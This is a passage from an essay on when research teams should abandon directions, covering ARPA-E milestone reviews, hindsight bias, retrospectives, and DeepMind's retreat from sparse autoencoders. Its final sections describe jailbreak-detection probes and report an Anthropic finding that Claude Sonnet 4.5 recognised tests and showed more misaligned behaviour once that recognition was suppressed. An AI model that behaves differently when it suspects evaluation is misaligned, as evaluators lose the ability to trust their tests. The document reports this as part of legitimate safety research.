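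Dunegan and colleagues found no support for reducing the risk of failure as a way to limit escalation. This makes it less certain that people will stop sooner if they are protected from the consequences of a failed project, which Simonson and Staw's results suggest. People who fear early termination also avoid trying new methods, which is a separate reason to protect them.

### How a research agency ends projects

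The most detailed figures on milestone reviews in research come from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology and copied much of its approach from DARPA. Its programme directors choose projects, agree technical milestones with the research teams and review progress every quarter. They rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed a milestone but can recover, and red if it has missed a major milestone and may not recover. According to the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, the directors must by law recommend ending projects that fall short.

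Teams seldom keep to their criteria. According to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, the agency ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, though 39% of projects had at least one quarter rated red, meaning they had missed a major milestone. If that share applies to all 440, about 170 projects missed a major milestone, and the agency ended at most about one in seven of them.

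This doesn't show that directors were too lenient, because many projects recovered. After a red quarter, 34% of projects had a better rating in the next one:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The National Academies use such recoveries to argue against automatic stopping rules. If the agency had to end every project after two red quarters in a row, it might lose a good one because the lead researcher was ill for six months. If a project's chance of improving doesn't depend on how long it has been red, about a third of the projects that this rule ended would have had a better rating a quarter later. The true share is probably smaller, since a project that stays red longer is more likely to have a problem that nobody can fix.

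But a project can also get a better rating because its milestones became easier. When a team missed a milestone that was too ambitious, the director often discussed lowering the target, moving the date or dropping the milestone. Directors also made later milestones harder when a team met the early ones easily. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and 17% had such changes in at least a quarter of their reviews. The real number of changes was probably higher, because the agency's database had no separate category for a revised target or date.

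Changing a milestone is often right, since a team learns things during a project that it couldn't have known at the start. But the agency didn't systematically record why it made each change, so its figures can't show how many projects recovered because the research improved and how many because the director lowered the target. A small team can avoid this problem by logging the reason in a sentence or two whenever it changes a criterion.

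Directors rarely terminated projects, and *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget or length than to cut it. On average, projects ran half a year longer than planned and received $0.2 million on top of an average award of $2.3 million. Projects with good ratings were likely to get more money, and those that missed major milestones were far more likely than others to end early. The milestones therefore affected directors' decisions, though directors didn't follow them mechanically.

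*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. It found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects whose timelines or budgets staff had cut were less likely to produce short-term results, such as papers or patents, than other projects of about the same final size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can limit the risk of funding bold projects.

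The comparison suggests that directors cut back the weaker projects. But a three-year project stopped after two years may have little to publish because the researchers had planned their main experiment for the third. Nobody knows what the shortened projects would have achieved with their full budgets. These studies also aren't fully independent of one another. Goldstein and Kearney consulted for the National Academies' review and co-authored Azoulay's paper, and Azoulay and Fuchs served on the review committee.

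ARPA-E also offers a rough field test of replacing the decision-maker. Its directors serve three-year terms, so 70% of projects had at least one change of director. The National Academies found no relation between a change of director and whether a project ended early or finished with a green or red rating. This seems to conflict with the experiments on executives, but the test was weak. With only 25 early endings, it had roughly a 70% chance of missing even a doubling of the termination rate. Projects that ended early also had less time to change directors, which would tend to hide an effect. Even the first director was fairly detached, since someone else was doing the research.

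### Whether milestones suit exploratory work

DARPA has changed its approach to formal reviews several times. In the 1960s and 1990s, it often relied on choosing the right people. Under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s, it emphasised milestones that projects had to meet to continue. Azoulay and colleagues note that researchers have rarely had access to the agency's internal records, so there is little evidence on which approach produced better work.

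They also describe a case for leaving researchers alone. In earlier work, Azoulay and others found that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who can change direction freely, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. A review can do harm if it makes researchers stick to a plan they would otherwise have improved. Azoulay and colleagues think ARPA-E avoids much of this harm because its programme directors do the exploring, by choosing new areas and a varied set of projects. In a small team the same people usually explore and do the research, so a review should let them propose a different route to the same goal.

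Milestones also need something to measure. ARPA-E's programme on electricity storage, for example, funded only ideas that applicants projected could reach $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that this style of management would suit a US programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody can in practice measure how well scientists understand it. The lie detector project is more like the storage programme, while a theoretical agenda such as MIRI's "deconfusion" is more like the brain programme. A team with a theoretical agenda can still hold reviews, but it will have to rely more on people's judgments of progress, so it matters more that some of those people have no stake in the result.

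### What a team of ten can copy

An ARPA-E director can end one project and still have others to manage. In a closed team of ten, the only people who understand a project may be the ones who approved it, and abandoning the team's main direction could cost them their jobs. Such a team can get some of the benefit of a new decision-maker in several ways, but most lack direct evidence.

The simplest approach is to have a different team member decide at each review. A new reviewer doesn't have to defend the last decision to continue. But if the whole team voted for the project at the start, everyone has some responsibility for it. The experiments with executives tested people who were new to the project when they made the decision, not people who had sat through every earlier meeting.

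A colleague from another project is closer to what the researchers tested, particularly if that colleague joined after the project began. They can probably compare projects well but may give poor probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration accuracy of a judgmental process that predicts the commercial success*, found this with experts at a programme that advises inventors. The experts rated 559 product ideas on 37 attributes and then forecast each idea's prospects. They ranked the ideas accurately by their chance of reaching the market, but their probabilities were systematically wrong because they focused on each idea's details and neglected how often new products succeed in general. A team should therefore give its reviewer the results of past projects along with the details of the current one.

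Colleagues who review a project may also have a stake in the outcome. A reviewer whose own project needs staff may gain if the other project stops. Two colleagues who review each other's projects may both be lenient, because each will soon need the other's approval. The team can reduce these problems by choosing the reviewer at random shortly before each meeting and never letting two people review each other's projects.

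An assigned critic has to make the best case for ending the project, but doesn't need to be independent of it. ARPA-E has a related practice called constructive confrontation, adapted from Intel, in which staff criticise the technical merits of each other's ideas without fear of reprisal. Several former programme directors told the National Academies that the worst thing that could happen to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. The practice is a habit of the whole staff rather than one person's role. The evidence for it comes from interviews, and nobody compared ARPA-E's decisions with and without it.

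An official from a Department of Energy office other than ARPA-E said that its managers stay much longer than ARPA-E's and develop constituents, which inhibits robust debate. Members of a small team may similarly avoid criticising a friend's work. Giving someone the job of critic makes the criticism less personal, but colleagues may take it less seriously if they think the critic is only playing a part. Choosing someone whose earlier forecasts for the project were low may help, because that person will probably believe some of the criticism.

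The team could also give each project a budget that lapses on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Projects usually continue unless someone is willing to argue for stopping them, and a lapsing budget would instead require someone to argue for continuing. ARPA-E does nearly the opposite, because it sets aside a project's full funding at the start and a director has to act to end it early. A lapsing budget is unlikely to help much if the project leader's friends approve every renewal. It can also push people towards work that will look good by the renewal date.

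| Arrangement | Closest evidence | Main weakness in a small team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stopping rule set by someone outside the project | Boulding and colleagues found that a predetermined rule was among the two best remedies for executives | The outsider may choose a poor threshold |
| A colleague from another project decides | The same experiments favoured a new decision-maker; Dunegan found conditional support in a working organisation | The colleague may compete for staff or expect a favour in return |
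| Rotating reviewers | No direct test; changes of director at ARPA-E had no detectable effect | Everyone may have approved the project at the start |
| An assigned critic | No direct test; ARPA-E staff value open criticism | Colleagues may discount someone who is playing a part |
| A budget that lapses unless renewed | No direct test | Renewal can become routine |

The evidence is strongest for having an outsider set the rule and a colleague apply it, and a team can easily do both. In the lie detector example, the only change the criteria need is for someone other than the project leader to set the 60% threshold. Assigning a critic is also worth trying without much evidence, since the preparation takes an hour or two. A lapsing budget is a larger change, so a team might test it on a few projects first.

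None of this works well for a direction that everyone depends on. If seven of ten members would have to find new work after it ended, rotating the reviewer only changes which of them has the conflict of interest. The team could promise everyone a fixed period of pay after a direction ends, perhaps six months, so that members can vote to stop without losing next month's salary. This would apply Simonson and Staw's finding about making bad outcomes less threatening, although Dunegan's result is a reason not to expect too much from it.

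A closed team can also get help from an outsider without revealing its methods. Before the work starts, the team and an adviser could agree that the research direction should end if, for example, no detector catches 60% of lies on new topics after four fair attempts. On the agreed date, the adviser needs to see only the results and the log of changes to the criteria. The adviser can't tell from these whether the test was fair or the team tried hard enough, but can ask why if the team has moved the threshold three times.

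## How to write a retrospective on an abandoned direction

A team can learn from an abandoned direction by comparing what it expected with what happened. Members shouldn't rely on memory for what they expected, because knowing how the work ended changes what people think they believed at the start.

### How an outcome changes memory

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments on hindsight bias. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened. That sentence was false for three of the four groups.

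Students who hadn't read an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one the reported outcome seemed more likely to the students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who had read that the British won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1.

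People can reasonably learn something from an outcome, so the first experiment doesn't prove that the students made a mistake. In the second, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In the third, students who knew the outcome guessed how students who didn't know it had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

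Fischhoff also describes a study much closer to a research team's situation. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the probabilities of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen. But almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened, so they could not have discovered from memory that they had underestimated those events.

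Three attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments, listed in FORRT's replication database under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, had mixed results. Chen and others (2021) tested 890 people and confirmed the second experiment, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and others (2025) did not find the bias. It may depend on the people or the materials, but a team can easily measure its own bias. Before anyone opens the forecast log, each member writes down the probability they remember giving.

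### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people could have known when they made it. At the milestone review in the previous section, Amina let the lie detector project continue at a 35% chance of success because the threshold was 20%. Her colleagues may call this a mistake if the detector fails, which is the more likely result, or admire her judgment if it works, although her decision and reasons are the same in both cases. They can make this error even if they remember the 35% correctly.

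A dated forecast removes much of the hindsight bias because nobody has to recall the number. An abandonment criterion limits outcome bias because the team agreed beforehand when it would be right to continue. Members can then ask whether Amina followed the rule and whether the rule was sensible. But probabilities don't preserve the reasons behind them, and Fischhoff's students changed their minds about the reasons too, so each log entry should include a sentence or two on the evidence that mattered most at the time.

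Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome did little good, so a team should try to find a judge who doesn't know it. An adviser or a new member could read the project's file up to a certain date and say what they would have done next. If the reader would guess from the request that the project failed, the team can hand over three old files, including one from a project that succeeded.

### Five steps and an invented case

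The team and numbers in this example are invented. Three researchers spent 27 months on lie detectors for language models. Their central bet was that one pattern of internal activity marks every statement a model believes to be false. They agreed to abandon the direction if their first four projects all failed. A project would count as a success if its detector caught at least 80% of the lies in an unused test set.

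The retrospective starts by restating what the team believed and how strongly. The three researchers remember giving the bet a 35% chance on average, but the average in their log is 60%. Without the log, they would have concluded that they had always had doubts and should have trusted them.

Someone then lists the evidence in the order it arrived, using dated messages and results. The list must include the evidence that favoured continuing, which is easy to forget once the direction has failed.

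| Month | Evidence | Logged probability that the bet is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Published work by other groups looks promising | 60% |
| 5 | The first detector catches 84% of lies and passes | 80% |
| 11 | The second detector, for a larger model, catches 82% and passes | 90% |
| 15 | In a side test on lies that nobody told the model to tell, the detector picks out the lie in 33 of 60 pairs of statements | 85% |
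| 21 | The third detector fails on new topics | 70% |
| 26 | The fourth detector, designed for lies that nobody told the model to tell, fails | 10% |
| 27 | The team abandons the direction | |

The third step is to mark the point at which the evidence should have changed the decision. The side test in month 15 is the obvious candidate, because guessing would have picked out the lie in about 30 of the 60 pairs. Suppose the detector should have been right 75% of the time if the bet was true, and 50% of the time if it was false. The result was then far less likely if the bet was true:

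(0.75 / 0.5)³³ × (0.25 / 0.5)²⁷ ≈ 0.005

The team gave the bet a 90% chance before the test, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.005 gives odds of 0.045 to 1, or about a 4% chance. On this calculation, the team should have stopped in month 15.

However, one researcher had written the code for the side test in an afternoon. If there was a 20% chance that a bug had reduced the test to guesswork, the odds become:

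9 × (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2) ≈ 1.8

A 65% chance was far too high to abandon the direction. The team should have spent two weeks repeating the test with new code. If the second test had had the same result, the team could have stopped in month 16 instead of month 27 and saved 33 researcher-months.

The person who does this calculation already knows how the project ended and could choose the 75% and the 20% to fit. So the team gives the file, only up to month 15, to a new member in her first week. She gives the bet a 55% chance and says she would repeat the test before doing anything else. Her answers give the conclusion some support.

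Next, the team assigns the gap between what it expected and what happened to one or more of four causes:

| Cause | What the team would find | What it should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad luck | The forecast was reasonable, and similar forecasts come true about as often as they should | Nothing |
| A wrong belief about the world | Fair tests went against the central bet | The probability of anything else that relies on the same belief |
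| Poor execution | The work did not meet the agreed conditions for a fair attempt | How the team works; the bet may still be true |
| A criterion that measured the wrong thing | Projects passed without getting closer to the goal, or failed while getting closer | The test |

The invented team has two gaps to explain, the false bet and the 11 wasted months. The original forecast may have been good, since 40% of bets with a 60% chance of being true turn out to be false. The delay was mainly the fault of the abandonment criterion. The test sets for the first two projects contained only lies that researchers had told the model to produce, and once one project had passed, the criterion could not be met, however badly the later ones went. Poor execution also contributed, because nobody checked the side test.

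Members will be tempted to blame bad luck when a direction fails, and one retrospective can't rule it out. Reviewing several together is a better test, because luck becomes a less likely explanation as more independent directions fail.

The team ends the retrospective by writing down one change to its practice and a forecast of the change's effect. Here, the team must test every new project's method within three months, on at least 50 examples from the situation the method is meant for. It forecasts a 70% chance that these tests will lead it to change or stop at least one of its next four projects. Each test takes about half a researcher-month, so testing would save as much time as it takes if it prevented a loss of 33 researcher-months in 1.5% of projects.

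One change per retrospective is enough, because a small team that makes five can't tell which of them helped and will probably forget most of them. If the forecast for the new rule turns out false, the team should consider dropping it. Otherwise each failure adds another rule, and after ten years the team has to work through a long checklist before starting any project.

### Successes and projects still running

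A team that studies only its failures can't tell which of its habits cause them. Suppose eight of a team's 20 finished projects failed, and six of those eight had skipped a pilot test. The team might decide to make pilots compulsory. The 12 successes could change its mind:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped the pilot | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 3 | 2 | 60% |

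Most of the failures skipped the pilot because most of the projects did. The team has no evidence here that pilots help, but only five projects ran one, so the team can't rule out a large benefit.

Successful projects also deserve a retrospective, because a team can succeed for the wrong reason and people seldom look for errors in a project that went well. If a detector works but the component the team thought essential turns out to make no difference, the team was lucky, and its next project may rely on the same mistaken idea.

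Projects that are still running belong in the comparison too, because a list of finished work leaves out failing projects that nobody has stopped. Nobody yet knows how a running project will end, so the outcome can't distort the review. The team could write a full retrospective for each abandoned direction and one page for every project that, in the last six months, finished or passed its first anniversary. A fixed rule like this keeps members from picking only the projects they feel like discussing.

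### Whether reviews improve later work

Most of the evidence that reviews help comes from short debriefs after training exercises. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). People or teams who discussed a recent performance did better than comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 20 to 25% improvement, which matches a rise in rank from the middle of the comparison group to above about 75% of it, not a 20 to 25% increase in output.

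The typical debrief in these studies was very different from a retrospective on a research direction. It lasted 18 minutes on average, and 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations of events such as medical emergencies. Unlike a medical team that can discuss a simulated emergency and try another the same day, a research team may wait years for its next direction and find that the old lessons don't apply. Many of the studies also didn't assign people to debriefs at random.

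Keiser and Arthur's more recent meta-analysis, which the American workforce centre QIC-WD summarises in *After-Action Reviews* (2021), also found that reviews improve performance. Reviews worked particularly well when people relied on objective records, such as a video or documents, rather than memory. This indirectly supports keeping a forecast log. Team reviews also worked better when the team led its own discussion, which is encouraging for a closed team. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found larger effects with a facilitator, but only two of their samples lacked one. QIC-WD notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training, so these findings may not hold at work.

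Research groups rarely review their projects. *Post-Project Reviews in R&D* (von Zedtwitz, 2003) reports a survey in which 80% of R&D projects received no review after completion, and most of the rest were reviewed without established guidelines. Most projects that companies stopped early never had a retrospective. In 2002, von Zedtwitz reported that only 3% of 63 R&D managers worked in organisations that reviewed every project, though 94% thought they should. Managers lacked time and interest, and the reviews they did hold mostly covered technical results and seldom discussed how people had run the project.

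*Learning from Post-project Reviews*, which describes five case studies at leading German companies, reports that even companies that hold reviews often do them badly. Goffin argues in R&D Today that many reviews miss the most important lessons and don't pass on what they find. The next project team may then waste time on a problem that colleagues have already solved. A team of ten can share lessons more easily, but it can still lose them when people leave.

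People may also find it hard to learn from their own failures. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) asked people questions with two possible answers and told them whether they were right. Either reply revealed the correct answer, but people learned less from being told they were wrong. They learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which suggests that they stop paying attention when their own failure hurts their pride. A team could therefore ask someone from another project to write the first draft of a retrospective. However, the experiments used quick quiz questions, and researchers who have spent two years on a failed direction may pay closer attention.

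### AstraZeneca's review of its own failures

The drug company AstraZeneca carried out one of the best-known reviews of a research portfolio. It examined its small-molecule drug projects from 2005 to 2010, when its productivity was below the industry average, and published the analysis in 2014. The company identified five main technical factors in a project's success:

- The drug acts on a biological target that matters in the disease.
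- It reaches the right tissue.
- It is safe enough.
- The company tests it on the patients most likely to benefit.
- It has commercial potential.

AstraZeneca began to organise its decisions around this "5R framework" in 2011. In 2018 it reported that its success rate, measured from choosing a candidate drug to completing final-stage trials, had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

The review may well have contributed to this impressive rise, but the figures don't show how much, because AstraZeneca changed many things at once. *Six decades of evidence*, a contribution to a debate about animal testing, lists changes in how the company chose targets and patients, modelled doses and assessed safety. It concludes that the figures can't isolate the effect of animal testing. The same objection applies to any other single part of the programme.

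There was also no comparison company that kept its old approach. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) reports a recent rise in productivity across the pharmaceutical industry, so AstraZeneca might have improved somewhat anyway. It had also started from an unusually bad period, and companies tend to overhaul their research after bad years. An unusually low result is likely to be partly bad luck (the optimizer's curse in reverse), so an average year usually follows a bad one even if nobody changes anything.

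A success rate also depends on which projects a team starts. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) credits AstraZeneca with publishing its figures but points out that they cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. Unfamiliar biology would be a harder test. A company can also raise its success rate by starting only its safest projects, without producing more drugs. It would get about four successful drugs from 100 candidates at a 4% success rate or from 20 candidates at 19%. A research team that reports a higher success rate after a retrospective should therefore also report how many projects it started and how ambitious they were.

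### Internal and public versions

A retrospective can be more candid if it stays inside the team. It can record things few people would publish, such as that a senior researcher ignored a warning or that two colleagues had stopped speaking to each other. The team should also keep retrospectives out of decisions about pay, or people will be as guarded in them as they would be in public. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on performance appraisals which found that people become more defensive and share less when they think an assessment could lead to punishment.

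The people who write an internal retrospective usually share the beliefs that led them to choose the direction. If they all think lie detection failed because the models were too small, nobody will object. An outside reader might know of a group that had the same failure with a much larger model. Outsiders can also catch plain mistakes. For example, a reader at a consulting firm corrected an error in Smith and Winkler's simulation.

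Publishing a retrospective can damage a team's reputation with funders and potential recruits, especially if other teams keep quiet about their own failures, but it can also earn trust. BioCentury praised AstraZeneca's openness, though by then the company had a much better success rate to report. AstraZeneca had taken a greater risk in 2014, when it described its failures and said it was too early to know whether the new approach was working. Teams will prefer to publish retrospectives that make them look wise, so the accounts that AI safety teams have released may be a flattering selection.

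A team should write the internal version first and cut it down for publication, because people who start with the public version may never write down the embarrassing parts. The published version can note the general subject of each cut, so that readers know something is missing.

A team can publish much of a retrospective without revealing secret methods. The invented team could say that three people spent 27 months on a way of monitoring language models, that they gave their central bet a 60% chance, and that their tests differed from the situation they cared about. It could also say that it should have repeated a test in month 15, and explain what it will now do differently. Outsiders couldn't check the technical claims, but they could criticise the decisions and use the 60% forecast and the 27 months in their own base rates.

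The team can also prove that it didn't rewrite its forecasts by publishing a cryptographic hash of its log at the start. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and changing a single word in the file produces a different hash. When the direction ends, an adviser who has agreed to keep the contents secret recalculates the hash from the original log and checks that it matches. The file should include some random characters so that an outsider can't guess a short forecast and test the guess against the hash. The team must also announce one log for each direction in advance, because otherwise it could publish hashes of five different logs and later reveal only the one that turned out best.

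A retrospective can give away a secret without describing any method. If a team says it dropped an approach because the results were too dangerous, readers learn that the approach probably works. The team could instead report the causes for several directions together, such as "two ended because the central assumption was false and one because of its possible misuse". But with only three directions, anyone who knows roughly what the team worked on might guess which one could be misused, so the team may have to leave out the misuse reason or wait several years to publish it.

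## What AI safety teams reported about directions they dropped

Few AI safety teams have published an account of a research direction they gave up. The most detailed is from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. In 2025 it cut back its work on a method called the sparse autoencoder. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published a frank account of a disappointing project in 2022. Other researchers have written about serious obstacles in agendas they are still pursuing. These researchers explain what they were betting on and what changed their minds, but say much less about what they expected at the start.

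### DeepMind's bet on sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into thousands of numbers, called activations, and a single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with a dictionary of many thousands of entries, called latents. Researchers train it to reproduce each set of activations as closely as possible using only a few latents. They hope that each latent will then stand for one concept, such as a question mark or a threat.

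In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic research on them. If the method worked well enough, researchers could translate any of a model's activations into concepts they understood. The team couldn't check directly whether it worked, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. Instead, the team measured how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the activations with a given number of latents, and designed versions that scored better.

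But nobody knew whether a better score, meaning a smaller error, brought the team any closer to catching a deceptive model. A perfect reproduction would have been a triumph but was unrealistic. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement from late 2025, calls the team's reliance on this score a significant tactical error. The team also thinks it learned little about its central question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the method. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change of strategy, that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024 either.

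Another common score averages ratings of how easy each latent is to interpret. An autoencoder could score very well if most of its latents stood for rare, simple things like particular pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable latents did nearly all the reconstruction. The team now also weights each rating by how often the latent is active.

### A test against a simple probe

The team eventually asked whether autoencoders helped with a task that people cared about for other reasons. It chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

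The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using examples labelled harmful or harmless. The team compared this with probes that used only one or a few latents from an autoencoder. It predicted that these sparse probes would cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

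To test this, the researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them in unfamiliar conditions on 3,850 others from different datasets. They used four jailbreaks in training and two different ones in the test. They also wrote harmless requests that contained harmful text, which a probe that reacted only to alarming words would get wrong. In training, for example, a user might ask how many words a dangerous request contained, while in the test the user might ask for the request to be repeated in capitals.

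| Probe | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| One latent | Couldn't fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reproduction of the activations | AUC lower by about 0.002 | AUC lower by 0.048 |

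An AUC of 0.999 means that when the linear probe compared a harmful request with a harmless one, it scored the harmless one higher in only about one in 1,000 pairs. With the autoencoder's reproduction, it got about one in 20 pairs of unfamiliar requests wrong, so the autoencoder was discarding useful information. A team that tested only on familiar requests would hardly have noticed, because the drop in performance there was more than 20 times smaller.

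The researchers tried to give the method a fair chance. After the first disappointing results, they suspected that their autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained new ones on conversations and also adapted the old ones. Both approaches helped, but adapting the old autoencoders closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The autoencoders helped in one way, by exposing a flaw in the dataset. In an early version, all the harmful examples were instructions, so only harmless examples contained questions. The researchers discovered this when a latent for question marks turned out to be one of the best at separating the two groups. Fixing the data probably helped the linear probe too, since it could have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders. But others had found similar flaws in datasets by looking at which examples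 a linear probe scored most highly.

### How the team decided to stop

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but did not think it was enough to justify changing direction. They also considered negative results on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). They thought the few successes in comparisons with other methods mostly came from narrow or contrived tasks, and that it should have been easier to find uses for a major advance.

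The closest supporting evidence came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They tested sparse probes on many datasets and found that simple methods could match them, even for uses that had looked promising at first, such as finding poor-quality data. A post about this research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those the researchers had posted a few months earlier. However, two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also co-wrote Kantamneni's paper, so the two projects aren't fully independent evidence, even though they used different data.

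The team lowered the method's priority about 11 months after naming it as the subject of both its main goals, but didn't give it up completely. It said it might return if it found an especially important and tractable project, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. Few teams think to write a criterion for resuming work, although this criterion doesn't specify how much progress would be enough.

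Smith and colleagues don't mention a criterion for stopping. They had reasoned that good results from the autoencoders on the task would justify more work on the method, and that bad results would give the team a test for measuring future versions, so neither result would have required the team to stop. The team did change direction after investing a year, even though escalation of commitment makes people carry on in that situation. But outsiders can't tell whether a written criterion would have led to the same decision six months earlier.

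The team probably could have run a rough version of the test in early 2024, since it needs only a trained autoencoder and a few thousand labelled requests. A failure then would have been less convincing, because the team could reasonably have blamed an immature method. But it would still have shown how much the method had to improve, and the team could have forecast when it would match the linear probe.

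### Did the test measure the bet?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed the lesson. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, which split activations into meaningful concepts and missed nothing, might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar requests. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought the arguments for this had been fairly weak from the start, so the failure gave him little evidence about autoencoders in particular.

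A small calculation shows how much depends on this objection. Suppose the team gave the method a 50% chance of being a good route to understanding models, and thought a poor method would match the linear probe 10% of the time. If a good method would match it 70% of the time, failure lowers the 50% to 25%:

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

If Marks is right, a good method might match the probe only 20% of the time. The probability that a good method fails to match it would then be 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the team should lower its estimate only to 47%. The experiment could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on this probability, which the team didn't publish beforehand.

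Smith and colleagues partly agree, saying they are now much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple concept, or the autoencoder may have learned the concept badly or missed it. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns just as clearly as real ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. The first and last explanations could apply even to a well-trained autoencoder. Another commenter in the same discussion added that an autoencoder loses some information, which puts a probe on its latents at a disadvantage. He suggested testing whether autoencoders help predict what a model will do next, because a model's concepts may differ slightly from the ones people use to label data.

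A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a method that fails at it has a real weakness, whatever the reason. He would have been satisfied if the autoencoders had performed nearly as well as the linear probe. He also said that team members disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved, and admitted that it was more emotionally salient than the rest of the evidence.

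Marks also argued that when a simple method works well, that should make sparse autoencoders look less useful and interpretability as a whole look less necessary, because people can do the task without understanding the model. He and his colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies, but someone later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks still believes that interpretability can help when nobody has the data to separate a good reason for a model's answer from a bad one, but that finding made him less confident that his method will work on harder cases.

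Researchers disagree partly because they had made different bets. Some wanted a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, which they could search for signs of danger. Marks thinks they should change their minds a good deal. He had treated autoencoders as an elaborate way of sorting activations into groups, and the test weakened that view much less. Several members of the DeepMind team now hold a similar view. A retrospective that doesn't state the original bet can't settle this kind of disagreement, because each side will compare the result with a different expectation.

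Researchers also contested the result on steering. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of song lyrics from Stanford about interpretability methods, mentions a paper written in reply to AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods had performed best. The paper's title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

### What the team changed afterwards

By late 2025 the team had moved away from the wider goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. The team is less absolute in its strategy statement, where it regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

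The team now tries to give every project a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a more distant goal. Researchers judge a task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. They also try the simplest methods first. When they explore without a fixed task, they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a way to test what they have found. If they can't find one, they move to another approach or project. Nanda calls the two-week limit aggressive, but says that most possible projects aren't fruitful and researchers need something that helps them drop those quickly.

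This is close to the abandonment criterion the team seems to have lacked in 2024, though a two-week limit suits small projects better than whole directions.

One of the team's main examples is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in the model, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

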